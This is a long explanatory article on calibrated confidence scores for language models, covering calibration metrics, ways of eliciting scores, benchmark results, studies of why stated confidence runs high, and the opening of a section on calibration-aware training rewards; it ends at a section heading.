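# Training language models to give calibrated confidence scores, and using the scores to decide what an assistant tells users

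## What a calibrated confidence score is and where an assistant would use it

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. They answer factual questions in much the same fluent tone whether they are right or wrong, so users can learn little from the tone about whether an answer is correct. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that a particular answer is correct. Scores are calibrated if, over many answers, they match the share that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, just as it rains on about 70% of the days when a good weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

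Developers can train a model to produce such scores, and an assistant can then use them to decide whether to answer plainly, answer cautiously or not answer. It is an open question whether the scores are accurate enough for this, partly because "accurate" can refer to two properties, and a score can have one without the other.

### From the answer to the user's decision

Someone writing about Canadian television might ask an assistant which American station first showed the reality series *To Serve and Protect*. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this as an example of the obscure questions that leading models still get wrong without a search tool.

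The model produces the name of a station and a confidence score of, for example, 0.55. The message policy is the part of the system that uses the score and the stakes to decide whether to answer plainly, hedge (use wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "probably"), look up the answer, ask or decline. A simple policy might answer plainly at 0.9 and above, search the web below that, and hedge if it cannot search. With a score of 0.55 and no search tool, the assistant gives the name and adds that it is not certain. The writer then prints the name, checks it or leaves it out. For a pub quiz, the same policy could reasonably answer plainly at 0.55, so it needs the stakes as well as the score.

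Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, describe much the same arrangement, with a controller that reads the model's signal and then retrieves evidence, asks a clarifying question, calls a tool or abstains. They point out that a score given at the end helps the controller decide how far to trust the whole answer, but doesn't show which reasoning step went wrong and comes after the model has committed to an answer. They therefore also trained models to emit a marker during their reasoning, at the doubtful step.

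The alternative to using confidence scores is to give the assistant a fixed rule, such as "hedge on medical questions", which it follows regardless of how likely the particular answer is to be correct. An assistant following that rule hedges when it gives normal human body temperature, which almost every model gets right, but states the name of the television station without hedging.

### Calibration and discrimination

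Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, and even a strong model's answers can be poorly calibrated. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and those answers were right 85% of the time. Both companies have since released newer models, but a builder cannot count on finding equivalent figures for them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

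Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their calibration. A small example shows how far the two properties can come apart. Take 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and three systems that score them:

- The flat system gives every answer 0.6.
- The split system gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right.
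- The inflated system sorts the answers into the same two groups of 50 but gives them 0.95 and 0.8.

The flat system is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are right. The split system is also perfectly calibrated, at both of its score levels. If an assistant hedges every answer scored below 0.7, it hedges all 100 of the flat system's answers, which is no more informative than a standing disclaimer. It hedges 50 of the split system's answers, including 35 of the 40 wrong ones, though it also hedges 15 right ones unnecessarily. Of the two, only the split system helps users decide which answers to check. The inflated system separates the answers exactly as well as the split system, but all its scores are at least 0.7, so the assistant never hedges.

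### Three measures and their weak points

There are $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has a score $q_i$ and a result $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between score and accuracy after one sorts the answers into $M$ groups by score, with 0 as the best value:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

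Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average score. The flat and split systems both have an ECE of 0. In the inflated system, scores are 0.05 too high for half the answers and 0.5 too high for the other half, so its ECE is 0.275.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. For example, suppose 50 answers have a score of 0.82 and 46 of them are right, while another 50 have a score of 0.88 and 39 are right. A single group from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average score and an accuracy of 0.85, so the ECE is 0. If the group is split at 0.85, the average score and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each half, so the ECE is 0.10. Grouping also affects the ECE of real scores, because models give most of their answers one of a few round-number scores, and a small shift in a boundary can move a large share of the answers into another group. For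 the same GPT-5.2 answers to one general-knowledge test, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups that each held the same number of answers.

Using more groups shows calibration in finer detail but leaves fewer answers in each group, which makes each group's accuracy noisier, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) explains. This noise raises the total, because the formula counts any gap between a group's accuracy and its score as error, even a gap due to chance. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias of the usual estimate is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Comparisons between sets of scores are more reliable than single values. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of one set of scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 across five groupings,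 but the set ranked worse than two corrected versions of it under all five.

**The Brier score** needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between score and result, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

The flat system's scores are off by 0.4 on the 60 right answers and by 0.6 on the 40 wrong ones, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The split system's is 0.15. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) shows where the difference comes from by breaking the mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the share of right answers. With 60% right, the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The flat system has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its score stays at 0.24, while the split system's discrimination of 0.09 lowers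 its score to 0.15. The inflated system has the same discrimination, but its miscalibration of 0.126 brings its score to 0.276, which is worse than that of the flat system, which gives every answer the same confidence.

That uncertainty term is also the Brier score's weakness, because it can make a confidence score look good for unrelated reasons. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Meta's LLaMA-3 had an ECE of 0.42 on questions in Chinese, the worst of any language tested, but its Brier score of 0.196 was second best among the languages other than English. Nearly all the answers were wrong, and the confidence was uniformly low but still far too high. A Brier score of 0.196 would still beat the flat system's 0.24. Brier scores are therefore comparable only on the same answers, or at least on sets with a similar share of right ones.

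**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer and bet that the right one has the higher score, and AUROC is how often you win. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, there are 2,400 pairs. In the split system, the right answer has the higher score in 1,575 pairs and the two tie in 750. Counting each tie as half a win, AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. In the flat system every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so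 the inflated system also gets 0.81, although its scores would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers hedged below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | all 100 |
| Split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 50, including 35 of the 40 wrong ones |
| Inflated | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.81 | none |

### The same gap in real systems

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares ways of getting a score from small models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including stated confidence, a score that the model writes out as text, and agreement, the extent to which ten sampled answers to the same question coincide. The models got 28% of 842 questions right. Stated confidence came close to the flat system, and had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near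 the overall success rate. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, by the discrimination term of the Brier score, and had the lower Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so a builder who chose by ECE would have picked the less useful score.

The inflated system also has a real counterpart in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 23,391 of its answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 79%, but 52% of the answers were right. The researchers fitted a correction on one half of the problems and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this. ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC stayed at 0.72. This correction, called recalibration, takes little computation because it only relabels the scores. It cannot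 make scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they didn't already. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 on mathematics and biology questions, so its scores held little or no such distinction to rescale.

Discrimination is therefore the scarcer property, and it determines how many right answers are lost when an assistant acts on a score. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a system with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce that to 5% by declining to answer, the system has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only from roughly 0.95 upward. They take this as a reason to give doubtful answers with a hedge instead of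 withholding them.

An assistant can also use confidence scores to decide when to hedge, which is less drastic than withholding an answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on a joint task in which a model placed pieces with a person's help. Uncertainty was measured by how widely the model spread probability over the possible moves, and this measure had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66. A rule that hedged whenever the spread exceeded its median would have flagged 57–68% of the wrong moves but also 41–48% of the correct ones, giving the person little reason to heed the hedges.

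### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

If a builder also wants to use a measure as a target, the system must not be able to improve its result by misreporting. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not gain by being dishonest, and he published the quadratic score in 1950.

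The proof takes one line. Say the true probability that the answer is right is $p$ and the system reports $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

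If the penalty were the plain distance between report and result, without squaring, it could reward overconfidence. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30. ECE has a different flaw, since any system can bring it near 0 by giving every answer the overall success rate as its confidence score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) relied on the Brier score's propriety when they added the penalty, exactly as written above, to the training reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

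The Brier score is not the right measure for every assistant, even though it is a proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that it equals the average loss over all the thresholds at which someone might act on a score, weighting each threshold equally. If an assistant changes its message only at a threshold of 0.9, it gains nothing from better scores around 0.2, but the Brier score still gives those improvements full weight.

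### What the probability refers to

When a model gives a 55% chance that a certain station first showed a certain series, the 55% describes the model's uncertainty about a broadcast that happened decades ago. Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote that once the model has answered, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or limited computation can still be uncertain. Similarly, a person can put the chance of heads at one half after a coin has landed under a cup, if they haven't looked. *It's all in your head* (2026) applies this view to probabilities in general, treating them as rational degrees of belief even where the doubt comes from real randomness.

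Nobody can test a degree of belief on a single question. Over many questions one can, and calibration is that test.

If the probability depends on the information the model has, it should change as the model works. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability of success given only the question from the probability given the question, the reasoning and the finished answer. Suppose a model solves six in ten problems of a certain kind. Before it starts, 0.6 is a calibrated score for each of them. After it finishes, 0.9 may be right for a solution that passed a check and 0.2 for one that led to a contradiction. An assistant can use the earlier score to decide whether to search before answering, and the later one to decide how to word the answer.

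Researchers call doubt that comes from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and doubt that comes from chance or ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty. Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give conflicting results. *Position* (2025) considers a case where only two explanations remain, and each assigns full probability to a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how much the explanations disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. A builder can measure calibration without choosing a definition, but the cause of the doubt still matters to the message policy. The same score of 0.55 may result from a missing fact, which a search could supply, or from a question with two readings, which only the user can resolve.

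### Faithful expression

The last step before an answer reaches the user is wording it. The wording is faithful when it expresses as much doubt as the model's own measured uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithfulness using two numbers for each claim in a response. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on how the response words it. Intrinsic confidence is the share of new answers that do not contradict the first when the model is asked the same question again, twenty times in the paper's experiments. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers.

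If nine of twenty new answers name a different station, the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.55. A reader would take a flat statement of the name as certain, so its faithfulness is 0.55. A reader might put "I think it was this station, but I'm not sure" at 0.6, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.95. Hedging too much lowers faithfulness as much as hedging too little. A plain average over many answers would give a high score to a model that is usually sure and never hedges, so Yona, Aharoni and Geva give every level of confidence equal weight. With this weighting, a model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. The Gemini and GPT models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when they weren't instructed to express doubt.

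This standard differs from calibration, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also stresses, because it compares the assistant's wording with the model's own confidence, not with the facts. If all twenty new answers repeat the same wrong station, stating it without hedging is perfectly faithful, and the writer prints an error. Yona and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper. They call such cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can remove, and argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal because everything it depends on is inside the model. That is a fair argument about what developers can achieve, but the writer wants to know how likely the station is to be right. If answers with an agreement of 0.55 are right only 30% of the time, a perfectly faithful "I think so" still makes the station sound nearly twice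 as reliable as it is.

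## Getting a score from a model that was not trained to give one

Most builders start with a finished model that wasn't trained to give confidence scores. They can still get a score from the probabilities of the words it writes, how often it repeats the same answer, a number it states on request, or its internal activations. Suppose someone asks a small model for the capital of Australia, and it usually answers Canberra but sometimes Sydney. The next few pages use this example, with invented numbers, to show the arithmetic.

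### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. If the question is multiple choice, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence score. Suppose the model gives 0.72 to B (Canberra), 0.18 to the other three letters together and 0.10 to tokens that are not options. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90, the total for the four letters, gives a score of 0.8.

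For a free-form answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If the model starts with "Can" at 0.70 and continues with "berra" at 0.99, the answer has a probability of 0.69. This is the probability of one exact string. It understates how likely the model is to name Canberra, because some of the probability is spread over other wordings, such as "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". The product also shrinks as answers get longer. Researchers often average over the tokens to remove this penalty for length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event.

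The score requires no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. The builder needs access to them, which many commercial services don't provide. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable values for DeepSeek's models or for OpenAI's o3. They also had a problem with models that reason before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, even if the reasoning was weak.

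### Agreement among repeated samples

A builder can instead ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer as the score. The builder first has to group the responses by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the score is 0.7.

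This works with any service that returns text, but the builder pays for ten answers instead of one, plus the grouping. It typically fails when the model repeats the same mistake, since ten answers of Sydney would also score 1. Ten samples also give coarse scores, and small models produce mostly extreme ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For 85% of the questions, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong.

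Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, based on pretraining, for why agreement can match accuracy even though nobody trains models for that. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the penalty is high when it gives a low probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on questions with an agreement of 0.7, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that answer would lower the penalty, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

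The argument also requires the model to be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach, because it has to adjust its first words to shift probability between answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected good calibration from pretrained models that answer in a word or a sentence. They did not expect it from models that reason step by step, or from models that have gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their tests on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched these expectations. This is a problem for people building assistants, because assistants run on instruction-tuned models and the strongest ones reason before they answer.

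### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a score. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, and tell the model that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. If the model answers "Canberra" and gives 90, the score is 0.9. This method uses only a few extra tokens and works with any assistant.

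A model's confidence score depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering, which earned 1 point if right and lost 2 if wrong, and passing, which scored 0. If all three formats drew on one underlying estimate, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers had set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but the three pairs of formats reached 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

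The models' stated confidence was also inconsistent with their decisions to answer or pass. About 87% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher. Under the points scheme, answering earns more points on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or higher.

### A classifier on the model's activations

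Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers, typically several thousand, that changes from layer to layer. These are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from them whether an answer is right. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. With only two activations, 1.2 and −0.4, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, the sum is 1.38, and the score is

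$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.38}} \approx 0.80$$

A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires a set of questions with known answers. The probe also needs the model's activations, which only the developer can see if the model is closed.

A probe may also learn to recognize questions that look hard while learning little about what the model knows. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, the probes began to work in very early layers, but in nine of eleven tests they did no better at that depth than the word-based classifier.

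### The four sources compared

Cacioli tested how well three of the scores separated Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones on 1,000 trivia questions. The token-probability score measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens.

| Source of the score | Extra cost | Access needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | token probabilities | 0.701 |
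| Agreement | several more answers, plus grouping | text only | no usable figure |
| Stated confidence | a few tokens | text only | 0.554 |
| Probe | labelled questions for training | activations | 0.805 |

Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but the confidence score in that result is the number of samples that were correct, which requires an answer key. Without one, a builder can only count how many samples agree.

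Ghosh and colleagues did measure agreement fairly in the comparison described earlier, and it had a better Brier score than stated confidence. Their probe scored 0.152, between the two. Stated confidence came last in both comparisons, at least for small models. Yet researchers now measure it more often than any other score in commercial assistants, for reasons that go back to 2023.

### How stated confidence became the usual choice

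OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer letters on multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely for the pretrained model, but much less well after the training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant.

That later training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) suspected that this pushes probability onto the preferred answer, whereas a calibrated model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. They tested whether assistants would be better calibrated if asked to state a number. GPT-4's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia, compared with 0.078 for the model's own probabilities. On questions about common misconceptions,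 the values were 0.350 and 0.445, respectively. Asking GPT-4 for four possible answers, with a probability for each, lowered the ECE of its stated numbers on the misconceptions questions to 0.198. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

Tian and colleagues could not use the models' own token probabilities, because most of the companies did not release them. They instead estimated the probabilities from ten samples grouped by meaning, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. The advantage of stated confidence was also mostly in calibration. They measured discrimination by the accuracy of the answers that remain when only the most confident are kept, averaged over all cut-offs. On trivia, samples scored higher than stated numbers, by 0.950 to 0.937 for GPT-4 and by 0.915 to 0.839 for Anthropic's Claude 1.

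Newer results suggest that stated confidence has less of an advantage over other measures. Michael and colleagues compared it with real token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from Meta and found similar calibration errors, often slightly lower for stated confidence. Even this small lead is doubtful, because the models had reasoned before answering, which inflates the token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence across several models, and 0.03 to 0.11 for a second measure that had already been calibrated. Recalibrating the stated numbers lowered their ECE to at most 0.032, but they still separated right from wrong answers less well than the second measure did.

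People still use stated confidence mainly because it needs only the model's text output. It also takes little compute and works in some form even when a model reasons for minutes before answering.

### What current models state

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups. These cover precise calculations, the position of objects after a series of moves, a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

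The table gives some of the results. Its fourth column, calculated from the second, is the Brier score of a flat system with the same accuracy. A model with a higher Brier score than this would have done better to state its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| | Right answers | Brier score | Same confidence every time | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
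| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The top two models and the volunteer have practically the same Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but the volunteer was better at knowing which answers to doubt. One volunteer is too few to settle whether models now match human calibration.

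Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last by a wide margin, so newer models were not always better.

Good scores are easier to reach on these questions than they would be in an assistant. The volunteer got 88% of the calculations and 92% of the spatial questions right, but only 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Giving every answer the success rate for its type of question, without judging the answer itself, would have lowered the Brier score from 0.208 to 0.157, about half of the improvement to 0.105.

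In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models on work closer to what people give assistants. The models had to answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and omits groups of five answers or fewer.

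| Model and folder | Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2 | 65.0% |
| Fable 5, full folder | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65.4% |
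| | below 60 | 6 | 42.5 | 16.7% |

An assistant could state an answer plainly when the model's confidence score is 0.9 or higher, and hedge otherwise. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol would state all 123 answers plainly, including the 21 wrong ones. Fable 5 would hedge 26 answers, including 8 of its 13 wrong ones. Because this policy would be useless with GPT-5.6-sol but fairly useful with Fable 5, builders need to test it on the model they plan to use.

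These figures are rough because they come from only 41 questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts. Across all six models in the study, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder came with a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half, which is still a lot for an assistant that relies on low scores to catch mistakes.

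Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found a similar pattern in formal logic. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, they had models fill gaps in equational proofs and state their confidence. Many of the models were badly calibrated, mostly because they were too confident, and the researchers warn against simply trusting answers whose stated confidence is above some threshold.

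### Hard and easy questions

Sánchez also gave the models an easier quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol got 97% of it right and stated an average confidence of 98. Its average confidence was about the same on the document task, where it got 83% right when given only the relevant documents. Fable 5's average confidence rose from 89 on the quiz to about 92 on the document task, even though its accuracy fell from 97% to 89%.

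Michael and colleagues studied this effect in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but generally underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Different subjects vary in more than difficulty, so the LifeEval test changes difficulty alone. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model then estimates the age at death and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for each estimate. On average, the models gave a probability of 34% for the 1-year margin, where the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%.

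Human confidence shows the same hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues suggest the same explanation for both, which is that confidence is a noisy signal and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, so the model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Models trained to reason did much better on LifeEval. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150. They also gave fewer round numbers, with multiples of 5 making up 61% of their scores, compared with 91% for the others. However, the test suits them because the margin stated in the question indicates how hard it is, and few users' questions include such a clue.

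Because of the hard-easy effect, a builder cannot fix the scores with one overall correction. Lowering every score by the average nine points would leave scores on hard questions still too high and make scores on easy questions, which were already too low, even lower.

### Why stated numbers run high

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or it could assess its answer while writing it and retrieve that assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family as Cacioli's. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model writes its rating. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow.

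Yet those activations affected the rating. When the researchers inserted the activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, and the opposite swap raised a low one. Swapping the activations at the next token had no such effect. In another experiment, preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and the answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Preventing it from drawing directly on the line break changed the rating in up to 21%. Much of the assessment therefore seems to be in place by the end of the answer.

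The assessment also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, the stated ratings were slightly less accurate than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Other parts of the network can push the confidence score up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. Sometimes the model's confidence dropped sharply, which meant it had been more confident in the wrong answer. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections raised the score. Fewer than 0.6% of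 the connections could reproduce most of the effect, and removing them reduced the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones by 74–79%. The most important parts were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues shifted the activations of ten such parts, which lowered the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.063 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. A slightly stronger shift improved the ECE to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score to 0.161. The answers did not change, so the stronger shift must have made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

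Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude that Qwen2.5-7B represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and does not use the first to set the second. They trained one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, and another to predict its stated confidence. The correctness probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

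The low cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes can weight the activations very differently and still make related predictions. Miao and Ungar also calculated the directions more simply, by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The cosine then reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, which means the direction for higher confidence pointed partly away from the direction for correctness.

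That would be a reason to ask for the rating in a separate request, but the evidence from larger models doesn't support doing so in every case. Tian and colleagues found that a separate request made ChatGPT's calibration worse on all three of their question sets. The reasoning models that did well on LifeEval solved the problem and rated themselves in one response. A builder should test both a separate request and a single response that includes the rating.

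Training a model to be an assistant probably inflates its stated confidence further. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged between 45% and 52% before instruction tuning and 88% after. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer responses that sound sure, models may learn from those preferences to state higher numbers.

If the fault lies largely in the last steps that turn activations into a number, training should be able to correct it. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence, which shrank the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to under 5. The training mainly changed how the late layers turn activations into a number, moving wrong answers from high to low confidence rather than simply lowering every score.

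## Training with rewards that pay for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers choose the scoring rule, so they could use this stage to correct overconfidence. The usual rule encourages overconfidence instead, because it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for a wrong guess. The confidence a model states has no effect on its score.

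### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

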